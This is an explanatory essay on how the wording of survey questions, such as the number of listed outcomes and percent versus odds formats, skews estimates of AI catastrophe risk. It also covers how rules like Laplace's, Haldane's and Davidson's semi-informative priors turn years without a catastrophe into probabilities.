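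The replication gives a rough idea of how large *w* might be. If people had no views about the weather, the support for Sunday was 1/7, or 14.3%, and *w* has to be about 0.26 to produce the median answer of 23.75% with the yes-or-no wording. The same calculation for the weekday question, with a support of 5/7, gives about 0.53. These figures come from the medians of large groups, and they differ enough to show that no single weight fits every question.

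Suppose a person's evidence supports a 2% chance of AI catastrophe, and *w* is 0.25. If she considers two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, her judged probability is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 14%. If she considers five outcomes, one of which is catastrophe, it is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 6.5%. Her evidence is the same in both cases, and both answers are far above 2%.

| Support for catastrophe | *w* | Judged among 2 outcomes | Judged among 5 outcomes |
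|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 14% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 26% | 11% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 42.5% | 35% |

The distortion is proportionally largest for events that the person thinks unlikely. With *w* at 0.25 and two outcomes, a belief of 40% rises only to 42.5%, while a belief of 2% rises to 14%, seven times as large. A yes-or-no question about AI catastrophe therefore inflates estimates by the largest factor among people who think it very improbable, at least if they judge it in the way this model describes.

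The exact numbers depend on the model. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* describes another model, for questions with two outcomes, in which a person gets her odds by raising the ratio of the evidence on each side to a power *k*. When *k* is 1, her probability matches the balance of evidence, and as *k* approaches 0, it approaches 1/2. If *k* is 1/2, a 2% belief (odds of 2 to 98) becomes a 12.5% judgement (odds of 1 to 7).

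People also seem to count outcomes when they learn something new. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, cross out those the new information rules out, and count what is left. In von Kries's problem of the two face-down cards, someone who starts from the three equally likely mixtures and then sees a black card would cross out "both red", count two remaining cases, and put the chance that the other card is also black at 1/2 instead of 2/3. She would be ignoring that she was twice as likely to see a black card if both were black as if only one was.

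### How much knowledge helps

Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject. But leading experts in decision analysis, who are trained in probability and whose job includes drawing up lists of outcomes for others, showed it too.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which sets out a theory of how people judge probabilities, reports that partition dependence is also stronger when people are less confident about what they have learned. According to the theory, people judge an event by calling cases to mind and combining them with a starting assumption that all the listed outcomes are equally likely. The more cases they have, the less the starting assumption matters.

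Suppose the starting assumption counts as much as one imaginary case of each outcome, and none of the real cases a person remembers is an example of the event. With no remembered cases, she gives the event a probability of 1/2 if her list has two outcomes and 1/5 if it has five. With five remembered cases, these probabilities fall to 1/7 and 1/10. With fifty, they are 1/52 and 1/55, both just under 2%, so the number of outcomes on her list makes little difference.

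On this account, it is reasonable to start from equal shares and learn from there. The problem is that the list came from the wording of the question, which gave her no information about the world. Relying on such a list does the most harm on subjects where there are few relevant cases to remember.

### Asking for a range

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A range could avoid partition dependence, because someone unsure which partition to use could give a range that covers the answers from several. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale (2009) tested this in two studies. They asked people without special training for a lowest and a highest probability, and found that these ranges also depended on the partition.

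But when the wording suggested one partition and the correct partition was another, some people widened their range to cover both. For the question about Sunday, that would mean a range from about 14% to 50%. Such a range is less precise than a single answer of 24%, but unlike the single answer, it shows that the person has noticed the conflict.

### Remedies

Attempts to correct biases present the problem differently, train people to think about it correctly, or do the calculations for them, according to *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin 2018). The results from expert decision analysts suggest that training alone won't be enough to correct partition dependence.

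Researchers could present the question better by asking about the same event under more than one partition. For example, they might put the yes-or-no question to half of their participants and give the other half a longer list of possibilities. Any gap between the two groups' answers would show roughly how much the answers depend on the list, and if there is no gap, the choice of list probably isn't driving them.

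Averaging the two answers doesn't remove the bias. In the example of the 2% belief, the answers were 14% and 6.5%, which average to about 10%. Both answers are too high because an equal share of either list is far more than 2%, so their average is too high as well.

The linear model can be used to calculate a correction instead. Going from five outcomes to two raises the equal share by 30 percentage points, and raised the person's answer by 7.5 points. Dividing 7.5 by 30 gives *w* = 0.25, and substituting this into the formula recovers her original 2%. Clemen and Ulu proposed their own simple correction based on the model, and reported preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence.

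Corrections like this need precise answers, but people tend to round. If the same person had said 15% and 5%, the calculation would give *w* = 1/3 and a support of −2.5%, which is impossible. The correction is safer to apply to averages of large groups, where rounding errors partly cancel. Even then, it assumes that people used the lists they were given. Someone who reads a yes-or-no question about Sunday may still think of seven days, and in the replication about a third of the people who read that wording answered close to 1/7.

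## Surveys that ask for the probability of AI catastrophe

Questions about AI catastrophe, unlike those about the hottest day of the week, have no known answer to compare people's estimates with. To find out whether a question's wording influenced the estimates, researchers have to ask it differently and see whether they change. In surveys about AI, the estimates have changed a lot, in one case by a factor of 600,000. The list of outcomes can't explain that change, and it's hard to tell how much it contributed to the others.

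### Two percent or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. They estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and from particular causes such as AI. The Institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

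When asked for percentages, the graduates gave answers between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The Institute then asked the same sample to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". It also showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

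| Group and format | Median, extinction by 2100 from any cause | Median, extinction by 2100 from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percent | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percent | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The expert estimate for extinction from any cause comes from specialists in several fields, while the estimate for extinction from AI comes from the AI specialists among them. All the estimates are for literal extinction, so they exclude lasting disempowerment.

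The graduates' median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and their median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, that is a drop from 160 million expected deaths to about 270. By comparison, the AI experts' median in the tournament fell from 6% to 3% after months of debate, in which the organisers paid people for arguments that their teammates found useful.

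### Why this is mostly not partition dependence

Both versions of the question have two possible outcomes, extinction by 2100 and no extinction by 2100, so an equal split gives each 1/2 whether people answer in percentages or odds. Clemen and Ulu's linear model mixes this equal share with what the evidence supports. In that model, anyone who gives the equal share at least 1% of the weight can't answer below 0.5%. The model can therefore produce an answer of 1 in 30 million only if the equal share has almost no weight.

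The scale and the examples did change. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1, and a chance of 1 in 30 million has to be written as about 0.0000033%. In the "1 in X" format, respondents only need to add zeros. The examples also gave people something to compare extinction with. Suppose someone feels sure that humanity is less likely to die out this century than she is to be killed by lightning. She can't consistently give extinction a 5% chance, but she may not notice this until she sees the figure for lightning.

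*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the Institute's research director, who called the public survey probably his favourite part of the project. Karger thinks that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, he says, she answered "Not zero. Maybe like 15%".

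The examples may have helped people say what they meant, or they may have lowered their answers. In a follow-up, the Institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. Karger isn't sure whether these people have very poor judgement about small probabilities or were using the bottom of the list to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers reflect their attitude and are not much evidence about the size of the risk.

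The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its results which mattered more. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One expected the list of tiny probabilities to have the larger effect. Another thought the format would matter even with few examples, because we usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. The first reader suggested a good test, which is to show one group the rare events as percentages and another group fairly common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

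The second set of answers isn't necessarily more reliable, even though people had more information when they gave them, because odds cause mistakes of their own. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people who compare a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance sometimes think the larger number means the larger risk. Someone who made that mistake while filling in the blank would write a bigger X to express more worry.

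The two versions roughly agree on how the risk from AI compares with the risk from all causes. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. A ratio of two medians is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can have a fairly stable view of which dangers are worse without a stable view of how likely any of them is.

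Researchers can test which format is more accurate by asking about risks whose size they know. Karger described an experiment, led by the Institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events with low and middling probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether this would hold up. Even a clear result for risks with known statistics, such as death by lightning, might not apply to extinction, for which there are no statistics.

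### Whether experts would do the same

An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament than among the public, because most of the experts already had views on these subjects and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they didn't treat 1% as the lowest possible answer even though they were answering in percentages.

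This is a reasonable guess, but a critic pointed out that an effect smaller than the almost millionfold one on the public could still be very large. If odds and examples lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. The Institute hadn't tried odds and examples on either group when Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024, although Karger said it might.

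The tournament's background material on AI also gave participants examples, in this case seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The experts' median of 3% is close to most of these. The list may have anchored the experts, or they may just have agreed with it, since the earlier estimates came partly from people like them.

### Five outcomes or one

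AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. One question comes closer to testing partition dependence than anything in the Institute's tournament. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome. An equal split would give each outcome 20%.

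AI Impacts also asked directly, in several wordings, for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. An equal split between yes and no gives 50% for each of these questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes results for the direct question, which 1,321 researchers answered with a median of 5%. The median for "extremely bad" was also about 5%. If researchers leaned heavily on equal shares, their answers to the direct question should have been much higher. In the linear model, someone who answers 5% to a yes-or-no question gives the equal share of 50% at most a tenth of the weight, even if her evidence puts the risk at zero. That is less than the rough estimates of a quarter and a half from the questions about Sunday and weekdays, so the typical AI researcher seems to rely on the list less than people guessing about the weather.

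The matching medians are weaker evidence than they look, because the two questions differ in more than the outcomes they list. Only the five-outcome question is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. A researcher who doubts it will ever exist has a reason to give a lower answer to the direct question, which could cancel out an upward pull towards 50%. "Extremely bad" might also cover disasters less severe than extinction or permanent disempowerment. And 5% is a round number, so people whose real estimates were 4% and 7% might both have written it down.

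The means are harder to interpret. The mean answer to the direct question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave much higher answers. Some of them may have written "50" to mean that they had no idea, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. If everyone else had answered 5%, about a quarter of all researchers would have had to write 50% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. More likely, many of those who gave high answers do think the risk is high.

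The five-outcome question makes it harder to use "50" to mean "I don't know", because nobody can give 50% to each of five outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%. We should therefore expect it to give a lower mean than the direct question, even if researchers had the same beliefs and the list had no effect on their medians. Comparing the two means would not separate this effect from partition dependence.

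*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For the wording with the highest share, the median was therefore at least 10%, or twice the median for the direct question above. Every direct question had the same two possible answers, yes and no, so the number of outcomes can't explain a difference between them.

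Most researchers also gave some probability to outcomes they didn't expect. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. An expert honestly reporting great uncertainty would answer this way, but so would someone who started with 20% in each of the five boxes and adjusted too little, and we can't tell them apart from the survey.

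### Other ways of moving an expert

Even AI researchers' forecasts can depend on how a question is worded. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. Since jobs are made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Some people dispute this, but the size of the gap surprised even the researchers who ran the survey.

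The survey's first edition, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found that answers depended on how the question was framed. Some of the researchers surveyed gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others gave its probability within 10, 25 or 50 years. A person with settled beliefs should give answers that fit the same probability curve either way, yet the two groups' answers differed on every question about timing. The survey team found no clear guidance on which version is more accurate.

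The way people enter a number also affects their answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open box, where people could write any percentage, with a line from 0% to 100% that they could mark. Fewer people answered 0%, 50% or 100% with the line, especially among those less comfortable with numbers. AI Impacts let researchers write any number, so more of them may have answered "50" to mean "I don't know" than would have with a line.

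Offering ranges as answers creates a different problem. The audience poll in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the direct question from 2023, but offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". These ranges are also a partition, but of the possible answers rather than the possible futures. If people had picked ranges at random, the average of the midpoints would be 50%, the median would fall in the 40–60% range, and four people in seven, or 57%, would put the risk at 40% or more. Before the talk, the audience's average was 50.5%, and the other two results were the same as for random picks.

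The match is striking, but it doesn't mean that people answered at random. After the talk, 61% chose the same range as before, whereas only about one in seven would have done so if everyone had picked at random again. Some may have remembered their first answer, since the event took only about an hour. People also had ordinary reasons to give high numbers, because they had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and were told to assume that nobody would obstruct the AI companies.

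The poll is still a reason to be cautious about comparing the audience's 50% with the researchers' 5%. The lowest range is one of seven options, and it covers every estimate below 5%, whether 4% or 1 in 30 million. Someone with only a vague feeling that the risk is "lowish" might easily choose 5–20% or 20–40%, which are labelled "unlikely" and "possible but unlikely".

### Three speeds of progress

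In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. One early question described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. An equal split would give each level about 33%.

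The Forecasting Research Institute asks how likely AI progress is to be slow or rapid, and what would happen in each case. The first question isn't about catastrophe, but it bears on estimates of risk because combining the forecasts for each speed into an overall expectation requires a probability for each speed. In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for instance, experts expected cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52% higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

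One critic objected that even the slowest scenario on the list assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that load the dishwasher. The critic thought this was already close to human-level AI, and that an expert who expected much less had no suitable option to choose. A commenter agreed that calling this scenario "slow" and putting it at the end of the list would influence what people thought of as normal.

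One of the report's authors defended the question. The panel had to say which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and the author thought the experts could understand that. Some of them had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Longer lists also make surveys more tiring, which lowers the quality of the answers.

The author is right that the list covers every possibility, but such a list can still influence people's answers, as the seven days of the week do. Suppose the Institute had split the slow scenario into "slow" and "hardly any". With equal shares, the two together would get 1/2 instead of 1/3. If the experts gave equal shares a quarter of the weight, the combined figure would rise from 28% to about 32%, and the figure for rapid progress would fall from 23% to about 21%. So the critic had a point, but the missing option probably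 didn't distort the results much, provided that experts give equal shares no more weight than this.

A more serious problem was that the Institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when it looked back at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. One expert might answer 23% for "rapid" because she thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone on the panel will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. Another might give the same answer because he is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of his colleagues to be more easily impressed, even though he thinks there is practically no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

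The author at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Asking people to predict the panel's verdict lets the Institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, and researchers have used similar methods elsewhere. But in early December 2025, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute revised the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress as the closest match.

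The correction also changes the complaint about the missing option. If the Institute added "hardly any progress" to the list, some panelists in 2030 would vote for it, so a good forecaster should predict a smaller share of the votes for "slow". This dependence on the list would be a bias only if her predictions for "slow" and "hardly any progress" added up to a different total than her prediction for "slow" on the shorter list, where "slow" already includes everything slower.

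### A test that would isolate the list

A survey can isolate the effect of a longer list of outcomes by giving half of the participants a yes-or-no question and the other half the list, but only if the event, time limit, assumptions and answer scale are the same for both groups. Researchers could give everyone the same short text, which defines AI catastrophe and describes four ways the century might go without one. A randomly chosen half would then divide 100% between two boxes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". The other half would divide it among five, one for catastrophe and one for each of the four other futures.

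Everyone has read about all the futures, so a difference between the groups couldn't come from the longer list reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten. A third group could get three boxes, one for extinction, one for lasting disempowerment and one for everything else. Dividing the probability equally among them would give catastrophe 2/3, so partition dependence predicts a higher total for catastrophe than with two boxes. Like the question about weekdays, this would show whether longer lists lower every answer.

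In the linear model, the person whose evidence supports a 2% risk answers 14% with two boxes and 6.5% with five, and would give a total of about 18% if the catastrophe were split into separate boxes. Real effects might well be smaller. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one the replication found for Sunday. The 80 experts in the 2022 tournament would have been far too few, but AI Impacts had enough people in 2023 to run all three versions. It would also be worth repeating the test with "1 in X" answers to compare the effect of the list with the effect of the scale.

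No one appears to have published such a test. The five-outcome and direct questions from AI Impacts come closest, but they differ in their assumptions and wording as well as in the outcomes they list. During the argument over the three scenarios, the author who defended them said that the Institute was including tests of framing in its panel and would share more later. If one of these tests changes only the number of answer options, it could show how much of an expert's estimate comes from the list.

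## Forecasting a first catastrophe from years without one

Someone who doesn't trust survey answers could calculate the risk from history instead. AI has never caused a catastrophe, and each year without one seems to be mildly good news. Laplace's rule of succession is the usual way to turn such a record into a probability. If an event has happened *S* times in *T* trials, the rule gives a probability of (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2) that it will happen on the next one. Statisticians call each occurrence a "success", even when the event is a disaster. For something that has never happened, *S* is 0 and the probability is 1/(*T* + 2).

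### The rule of succession

The rule assumes that the event has the same chance *p* on every trial, that the trials are independent, and that we know nothing about *p*. Laplace represented this ignorance by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The formula can be derived without calculus. Suppose we mark a random point on a line that runs from 0 to 1, and let *p* be its distance from the left end. For each trial, we add another random point and count a success if it lands to the left of the mark, which it does with probability *p*. After *T* trials, the *T* + 1 points, counting the mark, divide the line into *T* + 2 gaps. Because we chose all the points in the same way, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If there have been *S* successes, *S* + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of the mark, so the probability of another success is (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2).

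The rule starts from the fifty-fifty claim, giving a probability of 1/2 before the first trial, and lowers it after every trial without a catastrophe. It works as if we had seen one success and one failure before the record began.

The answer of 2/3 in von Kries's puzzle of the two face-down cards is what the rule gives after one success in one trial. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad showed that the same formula holds for an urn with any finite number of balls, if all proportions of black and white are equally likely at the start (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). As in the puzzle, if we instead treated every sequence of colours as equally likely, we would learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

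Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He placed the beginning of history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, in the past, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Zabell thinks the example may have brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Laplace immediately added that the figure applied only to someone who knew nothing else about why the sun rises. The same work shows that ignoring this condition gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance.

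### How long is a trial?

History isn't divided into separate trials the way dice rolls and card draws are. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show why this matters with an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Its architects want to know the chance of another ten years without one.

Ada, the chief seismologist, treats a decade as one trial. She has seen one quiet decade, so she puts the chance that the next will also be quiet at 2/3. Her assistant Byron treats each year as a trial and multiplies the chances of a quiet year for each of the next ten, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, which gives 11/21, or about 52%. Dividing the decade into *N* periods gives (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1). For months, the chance is 50.2%, and it approaches 1/2 as the periods get shorter.

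Ada and Byron disagree because they started from different priors. Before looking at any records, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. Byron gave it 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which is 1/11. If he had counted months instead of years, he would have given it 1/121. An even chance per month is a much stronger assumption than an even chance per decade, though the two may sound equally modest, because it makes an earthquake within ten years almost certain. The cube factory had the same problem with length and volume. Ada and Byron would have disagreed much more if the architects had asked them before the record began, because ten quiet years remove most of the difference.

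### A version without trials

To fix this, Sevilla and Erdil first replace the trials with a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate λ. If λ is 0.02 per year, one event occurs every 50 years on average. The chance of no event in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which doesn't depend on a choice of trial length.

We still need a prior for λ. Sevilla and Erdil require it to stay the same when we switch from years to months or any other unit of time. If *f*(λ) is the prior and *c* is the factor between the units, this means that *c* × *f*(*c*λ) must equal *f*(λ) for every *c*. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets the condition. It gives the same weight to rates between one event in 1,000 years and one in 100 as to rates between one in 100 and one in 10, because the faster rate is ten times the slower in both cases. (Invariance under a change of description is also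 a more general proposal for choosing ignorance priors.)

This prior gives the same weight to every tenfold range of rates, however high or low, so the total weight is infinite instead of 1. That does no harm if the data include both quiet stretches, which make very high rates implausible, and events, which make very low rates implausible. After *S* events in *T* years, the weight on each rate λ is proportional to λ^(*S*−1) × e^(−λ*T*). Averaging over the rates with these weights gives a chance of (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*) that the next *t* years will be quiet.

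When there have been no events, an infinite weight remains on rates close to zero. The formula then gives (1 + *t*/*T*)^0 = 1 as the probability of no event in the next period *t*. After one day without an earthquake, we would be certain that there will never be one.

To avoid this, Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success to the record, much as Laplace's rule does. The results are:

chance of no event in the next *t* years = 1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

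chance of at least one event = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

They reach the same formula in two other ways. One applies Laplace's rule with shorter and shorter trials and takes the value the answer approaches. The other uses a simple form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours patterns a short computer program could produce.

The unit of time no longer matters, but that alone doesn't justify adding exactly one virtual success. Adding half of one would make the chance of a quiet period (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−1/2), which doesn't depend on the unit either. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule works poorly when we have good reason to expect a long wait.

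Such choices matter less when there are past events to use, but for AI catastrophe there are none. Sevilla and Erdil, for example, estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gave 38% and Laplace's rule, with months as trials, gave 24%. Using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, the 1/λ prior gave 44% and Laplace's rule, with years as trials, gave 40%.

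### When did the quiet years begin?

To use the formula for AI, we have to decide when to start counting years without a catastrophe. The table applies the formula to the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, as an illustration of the method rather than a forecast.

| Start of the record | Quiet years (*T*) | Chance of AI catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 | 0.003% |
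| AI research begins as a field, 1956 | 70 | 12.5% |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, late 2022 | 4 | 71% |

Counting in months or in years now gives the same answer, but that answer varies by a factor of more than 20,000 depending on the start date. Averaging the three rows gives 28%, but this again assigns equal weight to each item on a list that someone drew up.

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) suggests a way to choose the start date. The report is about when AI will match human abilities, and it starts counting from a point where earlier failures are very little evidence about the chance of later success. Stone Age years without a catastrophe are very little evidence about AI, so this standard excludes the first row. The programs of 1956 couldn't have disempowered anyone either, which counts against the second row.

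The same reasoning may exclude 2022. If only systems that nobody has built yet could cause a catastrophe, none of the years without one are relevant. As *T* approaches zero, the formula's probability of catastrophe approaches 100% for any forecast period. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast period. A ten-year forecast from a four-year record is already questionable, and the resulting probability is high mainly because the record is short. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but AI systems become more capable every year, which could raise the risk.

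The physicist J. Richard Gott III reached the same formula by a different argument. His rule predicts how much longer something will last from its present age alone, and gives a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times that age. Applied to the years since 1956 without an AI catastrophe, the rule gives a 95% chance that the period will last between about 2 and 2,730 more years. Gott's main argument is that we have no reason to think we are observing at a special moment. Sevilla and Erdil note that assuming an observer is equally likely to look at any point in time has the same effect as adding a virtual success.

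*Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) rejects the indiscriminate use of Gott's rule. The earlier paper of the same title, which it revisits, explains that an age is data like any other, so one has to start with a prior for how long the thing will last and then update it on the age. This seems right, and it means that we still have to choose a prior when we use Gott's argument.

### Nobody remembers an extinction

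Ada and Byron would have been around to record an earthquake, but nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes this point about disasters that could destroy the planet. Every species that checks its records will find that it has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. This also weakens the argument that particle colliders are safe, to the extent that it relies on the Earth having survived cosmic rays.

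*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes the effect with a simple model based on the probability of a catastrophe and the probability that humans survive it. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 planets like ours, 50 would have no catastrophe and 5 would have one that their inhabitants survive. Only 5 of the 55 planets still inhabited, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their past, so people who estimate the risk from their own history will tend to put it far too low.

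Humanity's survival may be evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose the yearly risk since 1956 was either 10% or 0.01%, and both seemed equally likely at the time. Humanity had a 0.06% chance of surviving the next 70 years at the higher risk and a 99.3% chance at the lower one. Someone who counts her own survival as evidence will now be almost sure that the risk was low, while someone who thinks it can't count, because she could never have observed anything else, will still consider the two risks equally likely.

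If survival doesn't count as evidence, the rule of succession has no observations to update on. With each year as a trial, it would give a 91% chance of extinction within the next ten years, however many years had already passed safely. Anyone who holds this view needs a different basis for their prior. The problem is smaller for other kinds of AI catastrophe, since people could survive a lasting loss of control and know that it had happened.

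### Leaving room for "never"

Under both Laplace's rule and Sevilla and Erdil's version, the event is certain to happen eventually. After ten trials without the event, Laplace's rule gives only an even chance that the next eleven will also pass without it. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys objected that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

In 1932 another British scientist, J. B. S. Haldane, proposed an alternative, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau reconstruct in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023). Applied to catastrophes, it gives a credence of 1/2 to "this never happens" and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over all values of *p*, the unknown chance of a catastrophe in each trial. A run of *n* quiet trials is certain if catastrophes never happen, but has a probability of only 1/(*n* + 1) if *p* could be anything from 0 to 1.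 Such a run therefore raises the credence in "never" from 1/2 to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), leaving 1/(*n* + 2) for the possibility that catastrophes can happen. If they can, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), so the overall chance is the product, 1/(*n* + 2)².

After 70 quiet years, the chance of a catastrophe next year is 1 in 5,184 under Haldane's rule, compared with 1 in 72 under Laplace's. Even a small initial credence in "never" makes a large difference over ten years:

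| Initial credence in "never", 1956 | Chance of AI catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% |
| 1% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.17% |

We should allow for the possibility that AI will never cause a catastrophe, but seventy years without one are weaker evidence for it than these calculations assume. Wagenmakers and his co-authors discuss the Goldbach conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and any of the numbers they checked could have refuted it. The years since 1956 could hardly have refuted "AI will never cause a catastrophe" if no system was powerful enough to cause one, and even someone who thinks superhuman AI would be disastrous would have expected no catastrophe in those years.

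Haldane's rule also brings back the problem of trial length. With a 50% initial credence in "never", the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 0.17% using the table's one-year trials, but 1.2% using ten-year trials and 0.015% using one-month trials. Spreading credence evenly over the monthly chance makes 70 years without a catastrophe very unlikely unless catastrophes never happen, so the credence in "never" rises too quickly.

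### Semi-informative priors

Davidson proposes to replace the starting probability of 1/2 with one that draws on other cases. He developed the method at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Forecasting AGI in 2021, like forecasting a first catastrophe, meant estimating the chance of something that had never happened. He asks what someone should believe if she went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody had built AGI yet.

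Laplace's rule, with 64 failed years by the start of 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule starts with too high a probability. In 1956 it would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. People already knew that ambitious research projects take longer. Davidson compares using the rule to expecting a month-old building to stand for only about another month, although we know that most buildings last much longer.

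Laplace's calculation is one setting of a model with four inputs, and Davidson varies all of them.

| Input | Laplace's rule | Davidson's preferred values |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success on the first trial | 1/2 | 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate |
| Start of the record | 1956 | Mostly 1956, with some weight on 2000 |
| Virtual successes | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Trial | One year | One year, a 1% increase in total research effort, or a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system |

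With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the probability of success after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). If *N* is 300, 64 failures lower it only from 1/300 to 1/364. The failures are weak evidence because someone with this prior did not expect early success.

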